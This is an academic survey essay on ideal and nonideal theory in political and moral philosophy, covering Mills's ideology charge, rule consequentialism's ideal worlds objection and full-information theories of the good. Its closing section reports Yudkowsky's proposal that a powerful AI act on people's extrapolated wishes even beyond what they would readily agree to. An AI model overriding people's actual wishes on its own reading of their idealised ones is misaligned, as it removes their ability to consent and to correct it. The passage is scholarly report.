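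A group's low share of jobs is not unjust in itself. Left-handed people might hold only 5% of the company's jobs by chance. Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity offers a way to tell when a low share is unjust. It requires that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them have similar prospects, whatever their social background. The black residents' prospects are worse because their neighbours and relatives never worked at the company, so the result violates the principle even though no manager discriminates. Stahl cites Shelby's work as evidence that philosophers can extend Rawls's theory to racial injustice, whatever Rawls himself neglected.

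This reply defeats the claim that ideal theory is useless, but it doesn't restore the priority that Rawls gave it. Shelby shows that critics of injustice need principles, but they could get these from what Wiens calls an evaluative standard, without describing a perfect society. The principle of fair opportunity also doesn't determine the remedy. The company still has to decide how long to recruit differently, and what to say to a white applicant who has done nothing wrong and needs the job just as much.

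An ideal can also help people judge a situation in which they have no good options. Tessman (2010), in *Idealizing Morality*, accepts much of the case against ideal theory but worries that many of its critics ask which available action is best and may stop there. Tessman describes a woman who depends financially on an abusive partner, stays with him, and so fails to protect her child from abuse. Even if every alternative was worse, Tessman thinks the woman has still failed to meet a moral requirement, and that a theory should be able to say so. Nonideal theorists who deny this are idealizing too, because they assume that a person can always avoid doing wrong.

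Many philosophers would say that the wrong is entirely the abuser's and that the woman did what she ought to have done. They can still accept Tessman's point about standards. A theorist who lets the available options determine what counts as acceptable will expect less justice where there is more oppression.

### Who benefits from the ideal

For Stahl, a theory is ideological if it distorts people's understanding of society and, because of that distortion, tends to stabilise existing relations of power. Both conditions are necessary, so a true belief that discourages protest is not ideological, nor is a false belief that has no effect on power relations. To condemn ideal theory as such, a critic must show that all ideal theories meet both conditions, not just Rawls's.

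Mills argues that the distortion arises because a theorist must recognise every injustice a perfectly just society would lack in order to describe one. People who live in an unjust society, especially those who benefit from it, are bad at this, so their ideal will probably contain injustices they have missed. Stahl finds this argument compelling but replies that the same blindness affects people who compare imperfect options. A manager who sees nothing wrong with hiring on recommendation will include it in his picture of an ideal company and leave it off his list of problems to fix. Ideal theorists can admit that they are fallible and seek out the work of people from marginalized groups, as any other theorist should.

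Ideal theory is most likely to do harm by crowding out other work. If philosophers think it is the only proper method, supervisors will steer students towards it and departments will not hire people who study actual injustice. Stahl accepts that this could happen but doubts that it would show ideal theory itself to be harmful. A more radical ideal theory might have had better effects than Rawls's, and philosophers who ignored ideals might have written about small reforms instead of racial injustice. Even if the crowding out did cause harm, it would not show that the theory's content was distorted.

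Stahl proposes a different mechanism, based on a reading of Marx and Engels. People form concepts to deal with practical tasks and revise them as the tasks change. Once one class does the planning and another does the physical work, the planners may come to regard their concepts as independent of any practice. They also have the power to reject revisions that their subordinates propose. "Talent" is one of Stahl's examples of a concept that can become ideological this way. In the company, it might come to mean whatever qualities a present employee can vouch for. If rejected applicants said the word should also cover skills nobody at the company had seen, the managers would think the applicants had misunderstood what talent is.

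Stahl argues that ideal theorists treat "justice" like this. He says they assume that justice is the right standard for judging institutions and that people in a perfect society would still be guided by it, which leaves no room for subordinate groups to challenge the concept. His conclusion depends on the claim that political concepts get their relevance from particular social practices, which he defends as plausible but does not claim to prove. His objection also has little to do with idealization. Stahl allows that a theorist may imagine a perfect society as long as she keeps her concepts open to challenge, and someone who compares two hiring rules without any ideal in mind may be just as unwilling to reconsider what "justice" means.

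Others have turned the charge against Mills's side. *Nonideal Theory as Ideology* argues that nonideal theorists' method excludes utopian thinking and so risks entrenching an unjust status quo. It also argues that the whole debate is ideological, because it leads philosophers to think that the most pressing problems are about what they should think. *How Not to Be a Realist* (2024) makes a related complaint about political realists, who accuse moral critics of sharing the illusions of their time. Many realists equate politics with contest, which seems like common sense but may also be such an illusion.

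Kong (2017), in *"Non-Idealizing Abstraction" as Ideology*, criticises the kind of theory Mills recommends, which abstracts without idealizing. She suspects it pays too little attention to differences of power, which influence whose experiences theorists treat as important. For instance, a study of the company's black applicants might describe only the men and miss the obstacles black women face.

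These countercharges describe real risks, but they have the same weakness as the original charge. Almost any way of theorising can serve someone who wants to keep things as they are. Whether a particular method usually does depends on who uses it and what happens as a result, and nobody can work that out from a description of the method.

### From the model to the world

Táíwò (2022), in *Uncommon Features*, gives a different reply to the charge that ideal theory misleads. Following the philosopher Leif Hancox-Li, Táíwò argues that claims about the actual world are made by the people who draw conclusions from a model, not by the model itself, and that a model that supports one conclusion may not support another. On this view, critics of ideal theory have blamed models for the mistakes of the people who use them.

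Táíwò's main example is the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who designed an ideal form of democracy for African societies in which people decide by consensus, without competing parties. Wiredu drew largely on the history of the Ashanti, whose territory covered much of what is now Ghana, but meant his proposal for the whole continent. He did not discuss, for example, the history of Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda. Táíwò argues that Wiredu left such divisions out because a theory tied to one country's divisions could not also have guided people in Togo, not because he failed to understand how complicated African politics is. Since Wiredu was responding to the damage done by colonial rule, his work is also a strong counterexample to Mills's claim that ideal theory can only serve the privileged.

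Brännmark notes that idealized models can even expose injustice. The example of the company's recommendations falsely assumes that a workforce changes in neat cycles and that staff recommend people of their own race exactly nine times in ten. These assumptions make it easier to see how exclusion can continue after prejudice has ended. A theorist can also mislead people without assuming anything false. If she leaves biases out of her account of how people decide, people will seem more rational than they are. Mills himself accepted that omitting race, gender and class would be no great improvement on idealizing them. O'Neill's distinction therefore helps to locate mistakes, but it is not enough to separate good theories from bad ones.

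Táíwò defends the models themselves, but his defense doesn't cover people who use a model to excuse a flaw. For example, a manager might argue that his company should ignore race because a just society would, but that is a conclusion about the actual world. Theorists are partly responsible for such arguments. Táíwò grants that their choices about what to leave in a model "load the deck" for its later uses, and Rawls intended his ideal to guide people who face injustice.

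Stahl takes a test for these choices from the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns. A theorist may leave an unjust feature out of an ideal society only if it raises no question of justice that the theory is supposed to answer. A liberal theorist can assume there is no slavery, because liberal principles already rule it out. But she can't assume everyone has equal wealth, because she is supposed to say how much inequality is acceptable.

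By this test, she can't leave out past racial injustice either. Rawls wanted an ideal that people could reach from where they are, and any society they could reach would have their history, so she can't object that a perfectly just society would have no such past. Even once it was just, that society would have to decide how to compensate victims and remember what had happened to them. By the same reasoning, a commission on stolen land belongs in the ideal, since a just society that was once unjust might still need one. Stahl calls the neglect of such history a severe defect in existing theories, though one that a better ideal theory could correct.

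Only one of Mills's three charges survives these replies, that ideal theory misleads, and it applies to particular arguments, not to every use of an ideal. It succeeds when someone takes a rule that suits a society without a certain injustice and applies it where that injustice has left effects that the rule removes too slowly or not at all. In the company's town, the ideal would be a company that had once excluded black workers and had since remedied the exclusion. Its managers might one day have no reason to notice race, but they could not have reached that point in a reasonable time by ignoring race from the start.

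## Moral rules that work only if everyone follows them

The managers in the company's town went wrong by following a rule that suits a different society. Moral philosophers risk the same mistake when they judge a rule for individuals by asking what would happen if everyone followed it. Nobody breaks the rule in the world they imagine, so it can look excellent even if it leaves people defenceless against anyone who breaks it.

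### The murderer at the door

In a 1797 essay, Immanuel Kant considered a murderer who comes to a house and asks whether his intended victim is inside. Kant held that the householder must not lie, even to save her friend. If she says her friend has left, and he has in fact slipped out unnoticed, the murderer may turn away, meet him in the street and kill him. Kant thought she would then share the blame for the death, whereas if she told the truth she would not be responsible for what the murderer did.

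Few readers have found this convincing. In a 1986 article, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard traced the difficulty to two standards that Kant regarded as equivalent. The Formula of Universal Law permits people to act on a principle only if they could will that everyone act on it. A false promise to repay a loan fails this test, because if everyone made such promises, lenders would stop believing them and no one could get a loan that way. But Korsgaard argues that lying to the murderer at the door passes. A murderer normally hides his purpose, so he assumes that the householder doesn't know why he is asking. He would therefore believe her even in a world where everyone lied to murderers.

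The Formula of Humanity requires people to treat others always as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard takes this to forbid deception, because nobody can agree to a transaction when the other party hides its nature. This applies to the murderer too, so by this standard the householder may not lie.

Korsgaard proposes using the two standards for different purposes, on the model of Rawls's ideal and nonideal theory. The Formula of Humanity describes how people would treat each other in a world of good wills, and it remains the goal. The Formula of Universal Law sets a minimum that people must respect even when dealing with evil. The householder may lie to the murderer, but she may not deceive people just because it would do some good.

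This gives the householder a second rule for the conditions in which the first does harm, as well as blaming the murderer for that harm. But the second rule depends on whether the murderer announces what he has come to do, which seems morally unimportant. If he announced it in a world where everyone lied to murderers, he would expect a lie and search the house, so the lie would fail and the principle might not pass the test. Yet the friend is in just as much danger when the murderer announces his purpose, and in the actual world he might still believe the householder.

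### Choosing rules by their consequences

Consequentialists might expect to avoid the problem, since they care about results. Act consequentialists hold that people ought to do whatever has the best consequences. This view can require terrible acts. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a sheriff who can stop a mob from hanging five people only by framing one innocent person for murder. If nobody would find out, framing the innocent person seems to have the best consequences.

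According to the simplest version of rule consequentialism, an action is right if it accords with the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone followed them. If every sheriff framed people when he thought he could get away with it, the public would stop trusting the courts. So a rule against framing would have better results, even if breaking it once would save four lives.

Podgorski (2018, *Wouldn't it be Nice?*) points out that a rule has consequences only through some relation to people's lives, and rule consequentialists disagree about which relation matters. Some ask what would happen if people complied with the rule, and others ask what would happen if people accepted it, meaning they took it to heart but might sometimes break it. Both face what Derek Parfit called the ideal world objection. If everyone accepted the rule "never use violence", the world would be peaceful.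 But if a few people reject it, those who follow it cannot protect themselves or anyone else.

A rule that works only if everyone follows it can quickly lose its advantage. Let *x* be the share of people who reject a rule and attack others when it suits them. Suppose that "never use force" is worth 100 − 500*x* to a society, and "use force only in defence" is worth 90 − 50*x*. The defensive rule starts ten points lower because people have to learn to fight and will sometimes mistake a harmless stranger for an attacker. But each additional 1% of people who reject the rule lowers the value of the defensive rule by half a point and that of the pacifist rule by five points, because nobody resists attackers under the pacifist rule.

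| Share who reject the rule | Never use force | Use force only in defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 |
| 1% | 95 | 89.5 |
| 2.2% | 89 | 89 |
| 10% | 50 | 85 |
| 30% | −50 | 75 |

The rules are equally good when 450*x* is 10, so the pacifist rule is better only if more than about 97.8% of people accept it. Under a theory that assumes full acceptance, people should follow the pacifist rule even in a society where 30% of people are violent.

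Adding an exception for self-defence, the obvious response, would change nothing in a world where everyone complied, because nobody would attack. The rules with and without the exception are therefore equally good on a theory that looks only at compliance. Parfit notes that the same theory would rate a third rule just as highly. This rule forbids violence unless someone else starts it, and then tells people to kill as many others as they can. Brad Hooker, a leading defender of rule consequentialism, would settle ties by choosing the rule closest to conventional morality. Podgorski replies that if conventional morality included the third rule, people would then have a duty to follow it.

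### Lowering the level of acceptance

Most rule consequentialists writing recently have concluded that their tests of rules assumed too perfect a world. They propose testing rules at lower levels of acceptance, but disagree about which levels to use.

| Version | Never use force | Use force only in defence | Rule it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts the rule | 100 | 90 | Never use force |
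| 90% accept it (Hooker) | 50 | 85 | Defence only |
| Average over all levels (Michael Ridge) | −150 | 65 | Defence only |
| Each rule at its best level (Holly Smith) | 100 | 90 | Never use force |
| Best at every level (Parfit) | Best above 97.8% | Best below 97.8% | Neither |

Hooker's version allows rules for dealing with people who don't share the ideal morality, and it gives the right answer about force. But 90% is hard to justify over any other figure. At 98% the pacifist rule would win by 90 to 89. A defender who chooses the figure because it yields sensible rules must already know which rules are sensible.

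Ridge's variable-rate version averages over all levels of acceptance instead of choosing one. Since *x* averages one half, the pacifist rule is worth 100 − 250, or −150, and the defensive rule 90 − 25, or 65. But this method still requires choosing how much weight to give each level. The calculation gives a world in which nobody accepts the rule the same weight as one in which nearly everyone does. An average over levels from 96% to 100% would favour pacifism, again by 90 to 89.

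Smith suggested judging each rule at the level of acceptance where it does best, though she did not finally endorse the idea. She expected that level to be below 100% for most rules, because getting everyone to adopt a rule takes so much effort. That would not rule out pacifism here. Even if the effort of persuading the last few people meant that pacifism did best at 99%, its value there would still be 95, which is more than the defensive rule can reach at any level. Parfit's own version requires a rule to be the best one at every level of acceptance, and neither rule is in this example.

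Another proposal, from Kevin Tobia, is to judge each rule by the level of acceptance we can expect it to get. This at least connects the test to evidence. If people would find pacifism much harder to accept than a rule permitting self-defence, assessing both at 90% acceptance seems to favour pacifism unfairly.

Smith discusses a further difficulty for all the versions that allow for partial acceptance. Specifying what percentage of people accept a rule leaves open who the dissenters are. Suppose a rule tells the richest tenth of the population to give away half their income. With 90% acceptance, the result will be very good if the dissenters are poor, but the rule will raise nothing if they are the richest tenth. Similarly, the 10% who reject non-violence might be scattered across the country or might make up its army.

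### Benefits that never arrive

Podgorski thinks these repairs misdiagnose the problem. In his view, the problem is that no individual can bring about the imagined worlds, not that those worlds are too good. He calls this the distant world objection and illustrates it with imaginary devices. One will produce endless happiness if everyone does a jumping jack at noon. Another will destroy the universe if anyone does one while others do not. Most people won't jump, so jumping would be catastrophic. But the simple versions of rule consequentialism require it, or at least permit it, because a rule of jumping at noon would have wonderful results if everyone followed it. If a theory instead tests rules by supposing that 90% of people follow them, Podgorski changes the first device so that it works when 90% jump.

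The same thing can happen in a less exotic case. Suppose 30% of a society will be violent whatever the rest do. A foreign foundation has promised a gift of money worth 1,100 points if more than 80% of people accept the rule "never use force". The society can't reach 80%, so it will never receive the gift. But the gift counts in a fifth of the cases Ridge averages over, so it adds 220 to the value of the pacifist rule. That rule now averages 70, against 65 for the defensive rule. At Hooker's 90%, the pacifist rule is worth 1,150 against 85, and a gift of just 40 would have put it ahead. The gift therefore leads both theories to forbid self-defense, which leaves the society 125 points worse off.

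A rule consequentialist may reply that the theory should test rules only in normal worlds, without strange devices. Podgorski finds this ad hoc, since nobody ignores the effects of other machines when assessing a rule. The foundation example makes his point easier to accept, because donors often promise money on condition that enough others take part.

Podgorski argues that a theory based on compliance would collapse into act consequentialism if it let actual consequences decide whenever they conflict with the imagined ones. One could improve any rule that sometimes gives worse results than another available act by adding "except in exactly these circumstances, when you should do what has the best consequences". This applies to every such case, including the sheriff's. If rule consequentialists give actual consequences less weight, a large enough benefit in a distant possible world can still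 outweigh a disaster in the actual one.

The objection reaches well beyond consequentialism. Rumbold (2024), in *The ideal worlds objection*, says it also threatens a version of Kant's universal-law test and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In both, the verdict on a principle seems to depend on what life would be like if it were in general use. This is also why the murderer's announcement made such a difference to Korsgaard's test. Whether the householder may lie depended on whether the lie would work in a world where everyone lied to murderers, not on whether it would work on her doorstep.

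Podgorski exempts Rawls because his principles concern the justice of institutions. A theorist may judge an institution by what would happen if people complied with it, as long as she doesn't infer that an individual may act as though people do comply. The exemption therefore covers Rawls's account of a just society, but not someone who uses that account to justify trusting people who are known to cheat.

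### Counting only actual benefits

In *Solving the ideal worlds problem* (2021), Perl tries to keep the advantages of rule consequentialism without imagining other worlds. On what he calls the Patterned View, a rule's value consists of the actual good and bad results of the actions it classifies as right. The best set of sufficiently general rules determines what people ought to do.

In the sheriff's case, many fair trials have created public trust in the courts, so Perl credits that trust to the rule that requires fair trials. A rule that lets sheriffs frame people when they are unlikely to be caught gets credit only for the lives that framing saves. If the trust is worth more than those lives, framing is wrong, even though a single case would not damage the trust. Without the requirement of generality, the sheriff could propose a rule that everyone except him must hold fair trials, and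 that rule would get credit for both the trust and the lives saved.

Imaginary benefits can't distort this calculation. It gives no weight to the foundation's gift or to the peace of a society in which everyone has renounced violence, because neither will come about.

Perl also answers a case from Smith, who imagines factories along a river that stays healthy if at least 90% of them dispose of their waste elsewhere. Most don't, and the river is already badly polluted. Stopping the discharge from one more factory would be expensive and achieve nothing. A rule consequentialist who imagines general acceptance of the rule still seems to require the factory to stop. On Perl's view, the factory may discharge its waste if its owner reasonably believes that the river is lost. If the river is clean, the owner must not discharge waste, even if one factory's waste would do no harm, because the other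 factories' restraint keeps the river clean and this factory is not relevantly different from them.

But a theory that counts only actual benefits has trouble criticising a bad practice that never ends. Suppose a country always gives public jobs to officials' friends. Appointment on merit would be much better, but because it never happens, its benefits never exist. Perl responds that choosing a greater benefit over a lesser one is right, as long as this doesn't conflict with the other best rules, so each official should still appoint the better candidate. This explains why the individual appointments are wrong, but it leaves out the advantages of a whole system based on merit, such as encouraging people to study.

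Rumbold (2024) argues in *Does the Patterned View Avoid the Ideal Worlds Objection?* that Perl has not escaped the objection. He imagines a game show in which two contestants each press a green or a red button to win money for a charity. The charity can save many lives if both press green, fewer if both press red, and none if they press different buttons. Every previous pair has pressed green, but one contestant now announces truthfully that she won't, so the other ought to press red. Yet the lives that earlier contestants saved count in favour of the rule "press green", so Perl's view seems to imply that the other contestant should press green, which would save nobody.

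Perl could appeal to a better rule, such as "press green unless your partner is pressing red", which would get credit for the same successes and avoid the failure. Rumbold replies that actual events can also distort the comparison. If someone later invents a device that causes a disaster when a person follows the improved rule, and a person then triggers it, the disaster counts against the rule even for contestants who played years before. Rumbold concludes that the mistake is judging an action by patterns of behaviour, actual or hypothetical, that the agent can't affect. He grants that Perl's view gives definite values to conditional rules where older versions often can't.

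Rumbold also gives a more ordinary example than the far-fetched device. Most of the pain of an extramarital affair comes when somebody discovers it. Suppose a rule permits affairs only if they remain secret. If we assume that everyone follows it, we count the pleasure of successful deception but little of the pain. Rule consequentialists who instead imagine everyone accepting the rule can at least count the general loss of trust between couples.

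Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, instead concludes from these difficulties that rule consequentialists and many contractualists went wrong by turning the question "what if everyone did that?" into a test for all actions. The question is a good objection to one kind of unfairness. Someone who drops rubbish in a clean street, for example, enjoys the cleanliness that other people maintain by taking their rubbish home, while making an exception of herself. Salomon would judge each act by its own outcome, but count the act itself, including its unfairness, as part of that outcome.

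To show why the general test fails, Salomon imagines a world in which charities would end poverty if 90% of well-off people gave to them. Far fewer do, and the people who run the charities are so resentful that they do more harm than good with the gifts they receive. Nobody there should give, even though general giving would end poverty. Someone who keeps her money is not taking advantage of other people's gifts, because there is no successful scheme to exploit.

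This fits the other cases well. A borrower who keeps a library book exploits the honesty of those who return theirs, whereas a woman who defends herself against an attacker does not exploit the restraint of pacifists. But Salomon gives up the hope of deriving all of morality from one question about rules. He also has to explain when someone is making an exception of herself, which is hard because people who break a rule usually describe their own circumstances as special.

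### One person's share of a common task

Someone who knows that not everyone will comply still has to decide how much to do herself. Hooker describes a ship from which ten people have fallen into the sea. Each of the ten people still on deck could easily throw a lifejacket to someone in the water. If they all did so, everyone would survive, so each person's share is one lifejacket. But if one of them throws a lifejacket while the other nine stand and watch, few people would say that she may stop after throwing one.

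Murphy regards helping people in need as a shared project, so he holds that nobody owes more than they would if everyone did their part. This seems to let the passenger stop after providing one lifejacket. The limit is easier to defend when the sacrifice is large. If ending a famine would take £1,000 from every well-off person, and hardly anyone gives, the remaining need could absorb nearly everything that one donor owns. Under act consequentialism, she would have to keep giving until a further gift would harm her as much as it helped others. Murphy's principle explains why £1,000 may be enough. But on the ship, providing a second lifejacket would take almost no sacrifice. A defender might say that a passenger who stopped at one would reveal an appalling character without breaking a duty, but that is a strange thing to say about someone who lets a person drown.

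When others don't comply, a person could be required to do more than their fair share, exactly that share, or less. Valentini takes these three possible answers from the political theorist David Miller. In her own cases, it seems that the rich donor Sandra should do more than her share, the campaigner Hugh should do exactly his, and the lone protester Jason should do less.

The cases differ largely in how much further effort would achieve. Suppose Sandra's society has 100 rich people and 100 poor households, and each household needs £1,000 a year to escape poverty. Her fair share is £1,000. If nobody else gives, giving her share lifts one household out of poverty, while giving £10,000 would lift ten. Hugh's extra hours would achieve little. Jason's contribution, like that of the factory on the dying river, would achieve nothing unless enough others contributed too.

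Murphy's principle sets only a maximum, so it is compatible with what Valentini says about Hugh and Jason, but it conflicts with what she says about Sandra. One way to avoid the conflict is to say that Sandra owes the first £1,000 as a matter of justice and anything further as charity. Valentini mentions this reply without pursuing it. It might show that the state should not force Sandra to give more, but it leaves open whether she may keep the money. Valentini also notes that in some circumstances there may be no way to identify a fair share, in which case Murphy's limit could not be determined.

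### Acceptable with and without compliance

Murphy argued against Rawls that a theory of justice must have acceptable implications in both ideal and nonideal conditions. As Weinberg explains, Murphy was criticising the view that principles of justice apply to a society's main institutions and not directly to private conduct. This view may be reasonable where just institutions exist or are easy to create. Where they don't, a rich person who cares about global poverty might spend years campaigning for new international institutions with no result, when she could have helped many people by giving to an aid agency. Murphy thinks a theory that directs her towards the institutions may be intellectually interesting but fails as a guide to politics.

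Weinberg reports a similar argument by the political theorist Colin Farrelly about the cost of rights. Rawls gives basic liberties priority over economic gains, which seems harmless if those liberties need little protection. In a poor country with weak courts and a violent police force, protecting them could use up most of the budget for tiny improvements, when a fraction of the money would do far more to relieve hardship. Rawls partly answers this by reserving the strict priority of liberty for favourable conditions. But Farrelly can reply that protecting liberties costs money even in rich countries, because there are always some people who break the law.

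In the example of force, no rule met Parfit's version because none was the best at every level of acceptance. A rule can meet Murphy's requirement by being acceptable in both conditions, even if it is not the best in each. Suppose a rule is acceptable if it is worth at least 80 points. The pacifist rule is worth 100 under full acceptance but only 50 at 90% acceptance, so it fails the second test. The defensive rule passes both, with 90 and 85.

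The requirement can't do this without a limit on how bad conditions may become, as Weinberg observed. The defensive rule drops below 80 when more than a fifth of people reject it, and a society in which half the people are violent might need a curfew. The requirement also doesn't determine what counts as acceptable. If the standard were 90, neither rule would pass both tests.

Murphy's limit on giving has to meet his own requirement. The limit affects what people do only when some fail to contribute, because under full compliance nobody leaves a share of the work for others. So only cases like Sandra's and the ship can test it.

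## Defining the good by judgement under ideal conditions

Some philosophers define the good as what people would want if they judged better than they do, much as rule consequentialists judge a rule by its results in a world where people behave better than they do. These philosophers think that things are good because people want or approve of them. Critics object that people often want bad things. Defenders usually reply that those people would want something else if they knew more or thought more clearly, which makes bad desires a deferred flaw.

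Simple cases support the answer. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines being thirsty but no longer wanting a drink after learning that it is poison. He also imagines wanting to see a man hanged, then learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things that are good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

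### Observers and advisers

Ideal observer theories define right and wrong by the reactions of an imaginary judge. As Jason Kawall notes, philosophers have found such a theory in David Hume and Adam Smith, but the best-known explicit defence is Roderick Firth's 1952 article. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine them all, including what it is like to be each person an act affects. She has no personal stake in the matter and no special feelings for anyone involved, and is otherwise a normal human being. An act is wrong if every such observer would disapprove of it. If two observers reacted differently, the theory would not determine whether the act was wrong, so Firth needs them to agree.

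Full-information theories define what is good for a particular person, and the judge is an improved version of that same person. They have a common form:

*x* is good for a person if and only if that person, fully informed and rational, would want *x* for their actual self.

The words "for their actual self" matter because the fully informed self and the actual self need different things. A woman who knew every street in a town would have no use for a map, but she would want her actual self, who is lost, to have one. Nobody claims that such fully informed people exist, so these theories do not make the false assumptions about actual people that O'Neill criticized.

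Philosophers have proposed different versions of this definition. In 1979, Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him as a child might lose his fear in this way. In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed person would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who craves milk but doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If Lonnie knew this, he would want his actual self to drink water instead.

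Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), extended the idea from a person's good to reasons for action. He held that what a person has reason to do is what a fully rational version of them would advise. He has discussed a squash player who wants to hit his opponent after a humiliating defeat. If the player were calm, he would go over and shake hands. But in his present state he would lash out as soon as he got close, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. Smith thinks all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any situation. Brandt's and Railton's accounts don't need such agreement, since different things can be good for different people.

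Better information corrects only desires that depend on ignorance. Rawls, who also defined a person's good by informed choice, imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks. If the man would still want to count grass after learning all the relevant facts, Rawls accepts that doing so is good for him. Giving the man more information would not answer a critic who thinks he is wasting his life.

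### Whether one person could compare every life

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the attraction of a "birds-eye point of view" from which someone could see all her possible lives as she would see them while living them. Rosati and Sobel doubt that anyone could occupy this point of view. Sobel (1994) gives the example of a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses she might have, an adviser would have to experience each one, but after many kisses she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. Detective novels raise the same problem, since an adviser who knows every plot cannot find out what it is like to read one without knowing who did it.

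The order in which an adviser tries out different lives can also reverse her advice. Suppose she lives as a monk and then as a trader, and finds trading empty. If she had started with trading, she might have found the monastery dull. Ten lives can be tried in 3,628,800 orders (10 × 9 × … × 1).

A defender could have the adviser forget each life before she starts the next. But she must eventually remember them all at once to compare them, and she will then remember the monk's quiet days as someone who has also spent years trading. Her own character will also affect how she remembers each life, because nobody can be both as shy as one of her possible selves and as bold as another. Mark Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's deeper complaint that the limits this theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, people may treasure an old friendship partly because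 they have time for only a few.

The best reply is to require less of the ideal self. As Sobel points out, Bernard Williams required only that the ideal self have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine the options accurately. Both requirements are easy to meet in a choice between two flats, but much harder in a choice between careers or marriages, where people most need better judgement than they have.

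### Whether the adviser is too unlike the person advised

Even if such an adviser were possible, it is unclear why anyone should listen to her. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has lived a thousand lives may care about different things. She might see her actual self's life as a concert pianist would see life without hands, and want it to end. A defender can require that the adviser care about her actual self, but if caring about someone means wanting what is good for them, the definition of a person's good becomes circular.

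Rosati has a related worry about people who want to change. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, by Beaulieu, explains Rosati's view that full-information theories identify a person with her present motives, which may conflict with her ideals. A miser may admire generosity, for example, while his fully informed self recommends better ways of saving money. Beaulieu replies that the admiration is itself one of the miser's motives, so his fully informed self will take it into account. This helps if the admiration is strong, but a strong habit may still outweigh a weak ideal.

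Murphy compares this objection with the familiar objection to Rawls that an agreement between imaginary parties does not bind actual people. Full-information theorists have a better answer than Rawls, because their imaginary adviser starts from the actual person's desires. Railton accepted that a person's good must not be intolerably alienating. As Sobel explains, Railton thought this condition was met if the person's motives would respond to a better understanding of the options. For example, visitors to a town who ask residents where to eat do not feel alienated from the desires they form as a result.

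The restaurant example is persuasive partly because the visitor will soon test the advice by tasting the food. Someone has no such check when her adviser recommends leaving her religion or her husband for reasons that would take her ten years to understand.

### Enoch's question

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why theorists who think that desires make things good should prefer ideal desires to actual ones. He compares the ideal judge to a watch. People who want to know the time have reason to keep their watches clean and charged, because the time does not depend on what a watch shows. If a watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and people would not have this reason to replace a flat battery. Similarly, if some things are good whatever anyone wants, an informed and impartial judge is more likely to recognise them. But if the judge's attitudes make things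 good, this reason for improving the judge disappears.

An obvious reply is that ideal desires give more plausible results. Enoch thinks this makes the theory ad hoc, because many theories could fit the same results and a theorist needs some further reason to choose one. Another reply is that people already trust their desires more when they are well informed. Enoch answers that this is because they think they are discovering what is valuable, so the practice supports the view that value is independent of desire. He exempts theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel observes that this is a large exemption, since Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

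Sobel's main reply begins with a test to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her rinse her mouth between flavours and change the order in which she tries them. These precautions make sense even though her tastes determine which flavour is her favourite, because they help her taste each one accurately. Information likewise helps people's desires respond to what their options are actually like. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would have. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to give plausible answers would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

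A comparison with colour supports him. Many philosophers think that being red is a matter of how something looks to people, but they can still hold that daylight is better than a sodium lamp for judging whether a tomato is red.

Enoch also argues that actual desires are the natural starting point for anyone who thinks a person's good must suit her as she is. Sobel answers that people are alienated from some of their actual desires, as a smoker may be from his craving, but seldom from what they would want if better informed.

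Sobel's reply seems right about information, but it justifies only as much idealization as an accurate forecast requires. It doesn't explain why Firth's observer should be impartial, since a biased person can know exactly what an option is like. Sobel also concedes that a theory loses this justification to the extent that it cannot guarantee an accurate forecast, so his defence depends on how well he can answer his own objection about first kisses. Enoch maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dorsey later argued that both sides had overlooked the different roles that idealization can play.

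### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) uses informed desires to say what a very powerful AI should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded the institute that published the essay, opposes giving such a system a fixed list of moral principles, because whoever wrote the list might be wrong and nobody could correct it later. He proposes that the AI work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they would like to be, and had matured longer together. It should then act on the wishes they would share. How to make an AI pursue any chosen goal, and whether later systems could take over that work, are separate questions.

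Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but his "volition" is to have B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. So far this is a full-information theory applied to a single choice.

In a second case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. Sobel's defence of idealization would not cover this conclusion, which depends on Fred's wish to be a better person as well as on what he knows.

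Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is the extent to which a person's wishes are unpredictable, for example because they depend on chance.
- Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

Yudkowsky thinks people should act on a friend's extrapolated wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people predict such wishes badly and are too fond of interfering. He would let an AI act on extrapolated wishes beyond that point.

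### Old objections in a new setting

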